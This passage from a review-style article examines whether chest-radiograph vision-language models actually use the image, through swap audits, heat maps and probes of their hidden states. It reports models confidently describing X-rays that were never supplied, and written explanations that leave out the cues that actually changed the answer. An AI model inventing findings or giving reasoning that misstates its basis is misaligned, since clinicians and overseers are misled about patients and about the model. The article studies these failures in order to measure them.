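In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Mahshad Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight systems with open weights on 2,548 yes/no questions between May and September 2026. Five received both the radiograph and the question: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Mistral-Small-4-119B and two medical models, MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. (The last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters.) Two language models, MedGemma-27B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the question, to show how well the questions can be answered from text alone. The eighth system, a simple classifier built on the RAD-DINO image encoder, received only the radiograph.

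The questions came from three sources, all based on MIMIC-CXR:

- 452 questions about films on which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, so the answer was always "Yes"
- 1,400 questions about other films, with 50 positive and 50 negative films for each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal films
- 696 questions that quoted a sentence from a report and asked whether it described the film; 576 of these sentences contained a planted error

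For the 1,852 questions about findings, the researchers swapped in another patient's film in two ways. In a same-label swap, a film with a pneumothorax was replaced by another film with a pneumothorax, and a film without one by another film without one. In an opposite-label swap, the new film had the opposite label. Three measures describe what happened to the answers that each system had originally got right:

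- The unrelated-image answer rate is the share that stayed the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate is the share that changed after an opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium is the flip rate minus the share that changed after a same-label swap.

Subtracting the same-label rate accounts for answers that change simply because the new film comes from a different patient. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, answered 1,150 of the 1,852 questions correctly. It changed 25.7% of those answers (about 296) after the same-label swap and 48.4% (about 557) after the opposite-label swap, so its premium is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points. A perfect reader would have a premium of 100, and a system that gives the same answer for every film has a premium of 0.

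| System | Unrelated-image answer rate | Opposite-label flip rate | Premium | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (film only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | 72.2% (findings only) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 68.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 65.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 46.6% |
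| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 | 47.9% |
| MedGemma-27B (text only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 40.7% |

Lotfinia and colleagues sorted the systems into three groups using a rule they fixed before running the opposite-label swap. The first four systems in the table use the image, because their premiums are reliably above zero. LLaVA-Med-7B ignores the image and answered "Yes" to every question. The two text-only models had no image to use. Mistral-Small-4-119B is unstable, because it changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label was reversed. The groups were the same on 1,380 questions from CheXpert. The classifications of LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B may not hold for other copies of those models, because the team ran a converted version of the first and a compressed version of the second without checking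 either against the original.

The researchers emphasise that an opposite-label swap left about half of the correct answers unchanged, even in the four models that used the image. An answer stays the same if the model ignores the new film, but also if it looks at the film and misreads it, so the unchanged answers may only reflect poor film reading rather than reliance on the text. The RAD-DINO classifier, which has no text to rely on, kept about 40% of its correct answers after the same swap.

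A positive premium may reflect a model's use of shortcuts, because films with and without a finding also differ in other ways, such as the patient's position or the devices present. When the researchers kept only the 680 questions whose replacement films had the same view as the original, the premiums of the four models that used the image fell from 22.7–41.8 to 16.1–33.5.

Results are harder to interpret when replacement films are chosen without regard to the label. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) replaced each image with a very similar one and found that four 7-billion-parameter models lost at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. But two similar chest films often show the same findings, so the original answer may still be correct after the swap.

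### How far text alone can go

MedGemma-27B was given no radiographs but answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, more than LLaVA-Med-7B or Mistral-Small-4-119B. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points above Gemma-4-26B, because it answered "Yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings. On the 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% that always answering "No" would have scored. The 55.3% also excludes 251 questions that MedGemma-27B declined to answer because it had no image. Counting those as wrong lowers its score to 49.8%.

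A fairer comparison uses only the 1,976 questions that can't be answered reliably without the film, and measures balanced accuracy instead of plain accuracy. On this measure, Gemma-4-26B beat the text-only MedGemma-27B by 10.4 points, Qwen3-VL-32B beat it by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. The gains from seeing the film are real but small. On the questions about report sentences, neither Gemma-4-26B nor Qwen3-VL-32B had a clear advantage in balanced accuracy over the text-only model, which is a poor sign for using such models to check draft reports.

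Removing the film is a less informative test of image use than swapping it. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every film with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that use the image said "No" whenever they answered a question about findings, so their accuracy reflected how often "No" was correct. With no image, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about findings, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers and MedGemma-1.5-4B kept 42.4%.

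*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's refusal to answer without the image is informative only if the model doesn't also refuse with it. Gemma-4-26B meets this condition, since it declined only 53 of the 2,548 questions when it had the original film.

### Covering the finding

Swapping images doesn't show which part of the film an answer depends on. To find out, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area inside the radiologist's box on the 452 films that had one and counted how many correct answers changed. They then blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

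| System | Answers changed, finding covered | Answers changed, other area covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

The marked area matters more than other areas, though only slightly for Qwen3-VL-32B. About two thirds or more of the models' correct answers stayed correct when the marked area was covered. This doesn't prove that the models did not use the finding, because when two radiologists took the same test on 100 of these films, only 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers changed. This is partly because the boxes are imprecise. When two radiologists rated 120 of them, one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding and the other judged that 47 did.

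Models' use of the image also varies by finding. When the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, the four models that use the image changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air). For atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2.3% to 5.7%, so their answers barely depended on the image. A model may therefore pass the audit overall but fail it for a particular finding.

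Confidence could not be used to identify the answers that depended on the marked area. On average, Gemma-4-26B was 97.9% confident in the correct answers that changed when the finding was covered and 99.7% confident in those that did not, while the figures for Qwen3-VL-32B were 82.3% and 93.5%. Some difference in this direction is expected because less confident answers are easier to change, and the RAD-DINO classifier showed the largest gap (68.7% and 91.2%). The systems' average confidence in their wrong answers ranged from 80.7% to 98.0%.

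### Radiologists on the same questions

Two radiologists answered the same yes/no questions about 100 films with the finding and 100 without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that use the image detected findings about as well as the radiologists but gave far more false alarms, answering "Yes" for 40% to 49% of the films without the finding. The radiologists saw the films at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224, so the comparison was not quite even.

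The result reversed on a second set of 80 films, all of which showed the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "Yes". The text-only MedGemma-27B scored 83.8%, and the majority answer of three radiologists scored 76.3%. The researchers chose these films partly because the models found many of them difficult, so the exact scores mean little. But the reversal shows that a claim that a model beats radiologists cannot be trusted unless the test includes enough films without the finding.

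### Describing films that were never sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested how models respond to questions about images that were not supplied. They wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to commercial models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each model described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage. GPT-5, for example, wrote a normal report with Findings and Impression sections when asked to interpret a chest X-ray that did not exist.

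Instructing the models to rely on the visual evidence made the problem worse, raising the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. The models detected the missing image more often in their chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that hospital software would use.

What models invent depends on how the image goes missing. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a chest X-ray that they said was attached but was not. It named a disease more often than it called the film normal or gave no diagnosis. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) gave MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and CheXagent a blank image instead, and all three wrote reports without abnormal findings. The paper calls this a reasonable response, but it would be dangerous in a hospital, because a failed image transfer could produce a reassuring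 report on a sick patient.

A program that reads only the diagnosis field of a response would also miss a warning in the text and treat an invented diagnosis as real. In *Hearsay* (2026), which tested newer models, some responses included a note that there was no image but still had a diagnosis in that field. In the test condition where details about the patient affected the diagnoses most, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with such a note.

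Asadi and colleagues then ran six standard benchmarks, three medical and three general, without the images. Four commercial models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Lucky guesses inflate these percentages. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random without them.

More convincing evidence comes from ReXVQA, where researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat every commercial model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It could only have achieved this by learning patterns in how the questions and answers were written. CheXOne's high score on ReXVQA may partly reflect the same patterns, since it was also trained on the benchmark's training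 questions.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when the researchers told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when they asked the same questions without mentioning that the image was missing. They suggest that a model behaving as if it has an image uses cues that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but the extra instruction may also have changed how GPT-5.1 worked through the questions in general. The test covered one model, and none of the benchmarks was specific to chest films.

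If the guessing result holds more widely, it matters for benchmark design, because developers often identify questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter that removes every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing among five options would give about 20%, so the filter seems to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The filtered scores are better for comparing models than for measuring how well any of them uses the image.

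These experiments show that a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a model uses images. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show that models ignore images they are given. In the swap audit, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B often answered without a film, but when they had one, their answers followed the label.

Models can invent findings even when they are given an image. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) gave three frontier models a real chest radiograph together with a synthetic photograph of a patient. When the two did not match, the models invented clinically significant findings in the photograph in 45% to 57.5% of cases, compared with 25% to 37.5% when they saw the photograph alone. The invented findings tended to fit the radiograph: the models were using it, but it distorted their descriptions of the photograph. A reader can't detect such errors from the text alone, so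 *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of them in the model's hidden states.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A doctor can use this reasoning to check where the answer came from only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer. Suppose a prompt includes a note that a colleague suspects an effusion, and the model changes its answer from "No" to "Yes". Faithful reasoning would mention the note. Reasoning that instead described a blunted corner of the lung would look more professional but mislead the doctor.

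In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about chest films. They added cues to the text or the image and checked whether the models' explanations credited them. On this measure, called attribution, the commercial models scored 25.0% and the open models 1.4%, although some open models matched the commercial ones in accuracy. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did.

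An automatic evaluator scored the explanations, so the results depend on how well it agrees with radiologists. Moll and colleagues compared its scores with those of four readers, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.670 for attribution and 0.387 for clinical fidelity, but only 0.091 for how confident the explanation sounded. The attribution scores are therefore the most reliable, and they are also the most discouraging. Moll and colleagues also found that an explanation can mention the added cue without being based on the film.

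The way these models learn to reason helps explain the problem. CheXOne's training, for example, never checked its reasoning against the image. The text-only model that did well on ReXVQA also wrote explanations that Asadi and colleagues found comparable to the benchmark's own, and sometimes indistinguishable from them.

Some newer systems zoom in on part of an image as they reason. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, by replacing the enlarged region with one from the wrong place while leaving the written reasoning unchanged. The replacement had little effect on either model. This suggests that a zoomed-in view is not proof that the model used it, though the test used everyday pictures and the result may not carry over to radiographs.

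### Heat maps

A heat map highlights the parts of the image that supposedly led to an answer. Gradient methods produce this map by calculating how much a small change in each part of the image, or of the model's internal representation of it, would affect the answer. Attention methods show which image tokens the model drew on. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and measure how the answer changes. The simplest method is to ask the model to mark the evidence.

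It is hard to tell whether a heat map is right, because nobody knows in advance which part of the film the model used. A radiologist's box shows where the finding is, but the model may have relied on something else. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, dealt with this by looking for answers that demonstrably depended on the box. They asked six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters about findings that radiologists had marked on films from three datasets. They kept an answer only if it passed three checks:

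1. The model answered the question correctly.
2. The answer changed when an image-editing model removed the finding from the box.
3. The answer stayed the same when the editing model altered the rest of the film.

When the models answered directly, only 1,880 of the roughly 18,100 correct answers (about 10%) passed all three. The share was higher for the medically trained MedGemma-4B (17%) than for the general Gemma3-4B (6%). Some of the other 90% may still have come from the film, because the editing model may have failed to remove the finding, or the evidence may have extended beyond the box, as it does when a radiologist compares the width of the heart with that of the chest. But all the films showed the finding in question, so a model could also have been right because it tended to answer "Yes".

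Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing methods on the answers that passed. Their main score is the area shared by the highlighted region and the radiologist's box, divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 100%. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
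| Grad-CAM (gradients) | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Occlusion (hiding patches) | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Attention rollout | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Asking the model for a box | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention scored best among the existing methods on two of the three datasets, but its maps were of little use because they always covered virtually all of the radiologist's box and mostly highlighted areas outside it. Highlighting nearly the whole film would give a similar result. Asking the model to point to its own evidence, as a doctor naturally would, was among the worst methods. The six models did not include MAIRA-2, which was trained to mark findings and might do better.

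The scores partly depend on how the researchers turned heat maps into boxes, which was to keep only the brightest tenth of each map. Choosing a better cut-off for each method and model raised the average score from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion, and from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients, another gradient method. Even with these cut-offs, most of the combined area was outside the overlap.

MedFocus is the researchers' own method. It outlines 11 parts of the chest, such as the left lung and the heart's shadow, and blacks out each one in turn. It also blacks out some pairs, such as both lungs. Each time, it measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes:

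*effect of a region = Σ max(0, log p(token | original film) − log p(token | film with region hidden))*

The sum runs over every token in the answer, and MedFocus highlights the region with the largest effect. If no region has much effect, it highlights the whole film.

This works better than existing methods, but marking a whole lung locates a small nodule only roughly, and MedFocus scored only 14.9% on VinDR-CXR. Its best result was on ImaGenome, and it probably helped that this dataset supplied MedFocus's list of regions.

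Xiong and colleagues also report that the models relied on a recognisable part of the anatomy more often when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. That conclusion is doubtful because the formula adds up the effect over every token. A long explanation can therefore reach the threshold through many tiny changes, even if no part of the image matters much to the final answer.

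Companies are beginning to build such explanations into their products. Mall and colleagues describe tools for Harrison.Rad 1.5 that link each answer to a region of the film and give it a reliability score, but they call the tools exploratory and not yet validated. Xiong and colleagues tested only correct answers, because there is no agreed standard for what evidence a heat map should mark when the answer is wrong. Doctors would need the map most in those cases, and a plausible highlight could make a wrong answer more convincing.

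## Reading a finding from the model's hidden states

When a model answers "No" for a film that shows a pneumothorax, readers cannot tell from the answer alone what went wrong. The image encoder may have lost the thin line at the edge of the lung, or information about the line may have reached the hidden state at the answer token without producing a "Yes". Changing the decoder could help only in the second case. Researchers with access to a model's weights often use a linear probe to look for this information in the hidden state.

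### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether a finding is present. For a yes/no question, the procedure has five steps:

1. Show the model films with and without the finding, and ask the same question about each.
2. At one layer, copy the hidden state *h* of the token where the model answers.
3. Hold out some of the patients, and fit a logistic regression, *p = sigmoid(w·h + b)*, to the hidden states and labels of the others.
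4. Calculate *p* for the held-out patients and compare it with their labels.
5. Repeat at every other layer.

In the formula, *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the products and the constant *b*. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns this total, *x*, into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5, +2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* so that *p* is high for positive films and low for negative ones, but doesn't change the vision-language model.

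A probe must be tested on held-out patients. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, while a study may have fewer than a thousand films per finding. With more weights than films, a logistic regression probe can separate almost any set of labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the films used to fit it is weak evidence that the hidden states encode the finding. All of a patient's films must also go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe could score well by matching a patient's ribs or pacemaker to a film it was fitted on.

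Every film comes with the same question, so the hidden states differ only because the films differ. If the held-out AUROC is clearly above 0.5, information from the film that varies with the label has reached the answer token. That information could reflect the finding itself or something correlated with it, such as a chest drain.

Researchers keep the probe simple so that it detects information the model has already extracted and adds little analysis. They seem to lose little accuracy by doing so. In *MedProb* (2026), replacing the logistic regression with a small nonlinear network changed average accuracy on three sets of medical image questions from 81.4% to 81.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 81.3% to 80.9% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

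### Two models that never reported a pneumothorax

Kale and Bajwa, in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used probes to investigate two open models that had missed every pneumothorax in a test. Their test had 6,048 yes/no questions, each asking whether a ChestX-ray14 film showed one of seven findings. Every combination of finding, label, sex and age band contributed 72 films, so each finding had 432 positive and 432 negative films, with the same mix of men, women and ages in both groups.

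Kale and Bajwa tested five models. One was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Alibaba's general model, and two were medical versions of it, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. The other two were MedGemma-4B and MedVLM-R1, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. MedVLM-R1 answered "No" to 98.6% of the questions, so they left it out of the finding-by-finding comparison. The table shows the recall of the other four. "Infiltration" is an old label for a vague grey patch in the lung, and a mass is a spot larger than a nodule.

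| Finding | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Cardiomegaly | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Effusion | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Mass | 46.1% | 61.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Nodule | 43.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0% | 0% |

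HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen answered "No" to all 864 pneumothorax questions, and their explanations did not reveal the errors. HuatuoGPT-Vision often described the lungs as "well-expanded" on films that showed a pneumothorax.

Recall alone overstates some of the other results. HuatuoGPT-Vision had a recall of 48.4% for atelectasis, but it also answered "Yes" to about half of the films without atelectasis. Both failing models had a balanced accuracy of about 0.50 for five of the seven findings, so they failed on much more than pneumothorax. MedGemma detected nearly all the atelectasis but also reported it on 68% of the negative films. Only Lingshu had a balanced accuracy above 0.59 for every finding.

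Kale and Bajwa tested several possible explanations for the missed pneumothoraces:

- **Prompt.** They tried four prompts, including one that forced a one-word answer and one that told the model to act as a radiologist. Qwen never answered "Yes" to a positive film under any of them.
- **Resolution.** Neither model detected any of 100 pneumothoraces at 512 pixels or at the original 1,024.
- **Other findings on the film.** Both models also missed all 210 pneumothoraces on films with no other labelled finding. Lingshu detected 60.0% of these and MedGemma 35.2%.
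- **Size of the model.** Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is ten times larger, detected 19 of the 432 (4%). The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma detected 56.5%, up from 37.7% for the smaller version.

With the one-word prompt, HuatuoGPT-Vision's recall rose to 79.2% for nodules and 69.4% for effusions, but only to 6.2% for pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa use the nodule and effusion results as a control, to show that the prompt can produce positive answers for findings other than pneumothorax. But false alarms rose about as much as recall, so these results do not show that the model can detect nodules or effusions.

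The failure also occurred on SIIM-ACR, where an outline marks each pneumothorax. Qwen and HuatuoGPT-Vision again detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, not even the 144 largest. Lingshu detected 86.1%, with false alarms on 25.0% of the negative films, and MedGemma detected 47.0%, with false alarms on 4.9%.

Kale and Bajwa call SIIM-ACR an independent dataset, but according to *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation*, it is a subset of ChestX-ray14. The second test therefore used better labels on films from the same source, and it is unknown whether the result holds at another hospital. Filice, Stein and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing pneumothorax annotations using machine learning annotations*, describe using AI models to propose annotations for review, so the outlines were not entirely hand-drawn. This hardly affects the scores of zero, because occasional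 labelling errors can't explain why two models missed every case.

### What the probes found

Kale and Bajwa fitted their probes to the hidden state at the answer token. They split the patients into five groups and tested each group with a probe fitted on the other four. The table gives the AUROC at the last layer.

| Model | Pneumothorax, ChestX-ray14 | Pneumothorax, ChestX-ray14, positives without a drain | Pneumothorax, SIIM-ACR | Nodule, ChestX-ray14 |
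|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 | 0.684 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 | 0.619 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 | 0.549 |

On ChestX-ray14, probe scores clearly separate the two models that detect pneumothorax from the two that don't. Qwen's probe scores 0.545, barely above chance (95% confidence interval 0.507 to 0.583). On SIIM-ACR, however, the probes for both failing models score above 0.7. Kale and Bajwa concluded from these scores and Qwen's strongly negative Yes/No margins that pneumothorax is "represented internally but suppressed at the output".

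Kale and Bajwa also ran the probe at every layer. In Lingshu the signal was strongest around layer 27, close to the output, and in MedGemma between layers 19 and 24. In Qwen it peaked at layer 1, with an AUROC of 0.634, and then faded. They take this as a sign that the failing models lose information about the finding before producing an answer.

The evidence of fading is weak, at least for Qwen. The layer that scores best out of many will do so partly by luck. When Kale and Bajwa chose the layer without using the films they tested it on, the peak fell to 0.578, which is inside the confidence interval for the last layer. Layer 1 is also an unlikely place for a finished representation of a pneumothorax, because at that depth information has had only one chance to pass from the image tokens to the answer token. A weak signal there could come from a cruder property of the film, such as whether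 it was taken at the bedside.

### The chest drain

Doctors treat many pneumothoraces by putting a drain into the pleural space to let the air out. The drain is often easier to see on the film than the edge of the collapsed lung, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In ChestX-ray14, some films have a pneumothorax label even though the drain has already removed the air. When Kale and Bajwa asked whether a drain was visible on each of 150 positive films, MedGemma reported one in 54.0% of them and Qwen in 52.7%.

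Models hold information about chest tubes. Bouzid and colleagues found features in MAIRA-2 that match descriptions of chest tube placement and removal, and Kale and Bajwa could detect a chest tube from hidden states with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.98. Kale and Bajwa therefore ran three checks on whether their pneumothorax probes were detecting the tubes rather than the pneumothorax.

The first check kept only the 92 positive films that had no visible drain, according to model-generated labels. The AUROC fell for all four models, and for the failing ones it fell below 0.5, to 0.421 for Qwen and 0.411 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. A drain detector would score below chance here, because the check excluded films with drains from the positives but not from the negatives, so any negative film with a drain would outrank the positives. Lingshu (0.598) and MedGemma (0.631) stayed above chance, though with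 so few positive films each figure is uncertain by about ±0.06.

They then removed the drain from the hidden states mathematically. This involves finding the direction that best predicts a drain and subtracting each hidden state's component along it:

*h′ = h − (h·d)d*

where *d* is the drain direction, scaled to length 1. The AUROC for pneumothorax changed by at most 0.067, which seems to suggest that drains contribute little. But removing one direction may leave enough information in others for a new probe to detect the drain. The check would be convincing only if a drain probe failed afterwards, and Kale and Bajwa do not report testing that. A change of 0.067 is also larger than Qwen's entire margin over chance on ChestX-ray14, which is 0.045.

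The last check used SIIM-ACR, and Kale and Bajwa consider it decisive. Each outline in the dataset marks a pneumothorax that is visible on the film, so a film can't be wrongly labelled positive for one that a drain has already cleared. But the tube is still on the film, and a probe can still use it to predict the label.

Tubes are in fact a strong cue in SIIM-ACR. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, took a balanced sample from the collection and counted chest tubes in 1,753 of 2,379 films with a pneumothorax (74%) and in 266 of 2,379 without one (11%). A reader who looked only for a tube would have an AUROC of:

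*0.5 + (0.737 − 0.112) / 2 = 0.81*

This is higher than the probe scores for Qwen (0.716) and HuatuoGPT-Vision (0.746). The probes could therefore reach those scores even if the models' hidden states contained no information about the collapsed lung.

Whether chest tubes explain the whole result depends on how well a probe can detect them from each model's hidden states. A probe that separated films with and without tubes at an AUROC of 0.85, and used nothing else, would score about 0.72 for pneumothorax, the same as Qwen. At 0.70, the bottom of the range Kale and Bajwa measured, it would score only about 0.63, so tubes alone would not explain Qwen's score. They don't report which model had which score for tubes. The claim that the two failing models encode pneumothorax may therefore be true, but it is unproven.

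The evidence is stronger for Lingshu and MedGemma. Their scores on SIIM-ACR exceed 0.81, which tubes alone can't explain if the tube counts are accurate, but Li and colleagues do not say who labelled the tubes.

The higher scores on SIIM-ACR than on ChestX-ray14 are also ambiguous. Kale and Bajwa credit the cleaner labels, but drains may predict the label better in SIIM-ACR. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used part of ChestX-ray14 for testing in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. In that part, 63% of positive films and 46% of negative ones had a drain label, so a reader who looked only for drains would score 0.59. The 46% may be far off, because it comes from a classifier trained only on films with a pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five films and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain". Better drain labels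 could show which explanation is right.

### Separating the drain from the disease

A good overall score on SIIM-ACR can be misleading. In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary image classifier on the collection's yes/no labels. Its AUROC was 0.909 on the whole test set, but only 0.455 on films where relying on the tube would give the wrong answer (pneumothoraces without a tube and tubes without a pneumothorax).

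On the same difficult films, a model trained to mark the outline of the pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.455 for the classifier trained on yes/no labels. The outlines therefore help when a model learns from their position. Kale and Bajwa used them only to decide which films were positive, so their probes also learned from yes/no labels.

Linear probes have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues fitted them to the outputs of eight image encoders, six of which had medical training, and looked at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces. Depending on the encoder, the probes detected 84% to 97% of these cases when a chest tube was present and 44% to 58% when there was no tube. The rates were 94% and 52% for RAD-DINO, and 96% and 50% for MedSigLIP, a medical encoder from Google.

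The results without a tube were probably better than random guessing, although Li and colleagues describe them as no better. A recall of 50% is at chance only if half of the negative films also trigger an alarm, which is unlikely given the probes' high overall AUROCs (0.870 to 0.964). The gap between films with and without tubes is still strong evidence that the probes relied on tubes. The pneumothoraces in the two groups were also similar in size, so a size difference is a less likely explanation for the gap.

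The hidden state may still encode the disease even if a probe relies on drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) explains that if a drain predicts the label in the training data, a classifier fitted to minimise its errors will tend to use it, even if the encoder also supplies good information about the lung. Freezing the encoder does not prevent this.

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on CheXpert films in which three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and three quarters of the other films did not. The AUROC was 0.995 on test films where relying on the drain gave the right answer and 0.226 where it gave the wrong one. The researchers then recalibrated the scores separately for films with and without a drain, so that the presence of a drain no longer raised a film's score. This brought the AUROC to 0.73 in both tests. The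 classifier had kept useful information about the pneumothorax, but its reliance on the drain had masked it. The test sets contained only 100 films in total, and the correction requires knowing which films contain a drain.

Scores below 0.5 for Qwen and HuatuoGPT-Vision on pneumothorax films without a drain therefore don't prove that these models lack any trace of the finding. A better test would be to fit and test the probe only on films without a drain. Li and colleagues' sample should have enough of these, with 626 that show a pneumothorax and 2,113 that don't.

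Pedersen and colleagues come close to this test with MedCLIP, a model that matches chest films with text but doesn't write reports. They fitted linear probes to 69,625 ChestX-ray14 films, and the AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among films with a drain and 0.812 among those without. If the drain labels were reliable, this would be good evidence that an encoder can represent pneumothorax apart from the drain. An earlier classifier that Pedersen and colleagues cite had a much wider gap on the same collection, with 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on those without.

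Pedersen and colleagues placed 17 probes along MedCLIP's encoder to see where drains begin to affect the result. The probes' confidence in positive films rose sharply from the thirteenth of the encoder's 16 blocks. The researchers link this rise to drains because earlier experiments with artificial marks had found that small, localised shortcuts emerge late in a network. But confidence also rose for positive films without a drain, and a pneumothorax is itself a localised finding, so the disease could produce the same pattern.

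### Probing the encoder and the decoder separately

Kale and Bajwa probed the hidden state at the answer token, where the model has combined the film with the question. If a probe on the image encoder, an earlier stage, can detect the finding but a probe on the answer token cannot, the information was probably lost between the two.

Mohammadi's *Where Does Negation Understanding Break Down in Generative Vision-Language Models?* uses linear probes to find where LLaVA-Med begins to confuse the presence of a finding with its absence. The study fits a separate probe to the image encoder's output for each of 13 conditions, using MIMIC-CXR films that are half positive and half negative for that condition. A high score would suggest that the encoder passes on enough information and that the later language-processing stages cause the errors. The abstract gives no scores.

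LLaVA-Med is a good model for testing whether a finding can be read from hidden states, since its 7-billion-parameter version answered "Yes" to every question in the swap audit, whatever the film showed. A high score could still reflect the drains, pacemakers and bedside views that accompany a condition, because balancing positive and negative films does not balance these. Each condition would need a separate check, which should be easier for conditions that have no characteristic device.

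In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed probes at every layer of 14 open medical models, including versions of Lingshu, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-Vision. The task was to distinguish pneumonia from normal chest films in children aged one to five in Guangzhou. The probes were small two-layer networks, which can detect more complicated patterns than linear probes can.

The adapter, which converts the encoder's output for the language model, had almost no effect on how accurately the probes read the label. The effect of the language model's layers varied more between models. In some, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the first layer and then recovered, in some it stayed level, and in others it declined gradually. On the chest films, accuracy sometimes also declined within the encoder. These results suggest that medical models don't all lose a finding in the same place,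 so a fix that works for one model may do nothing for another.

### What a readable finding means

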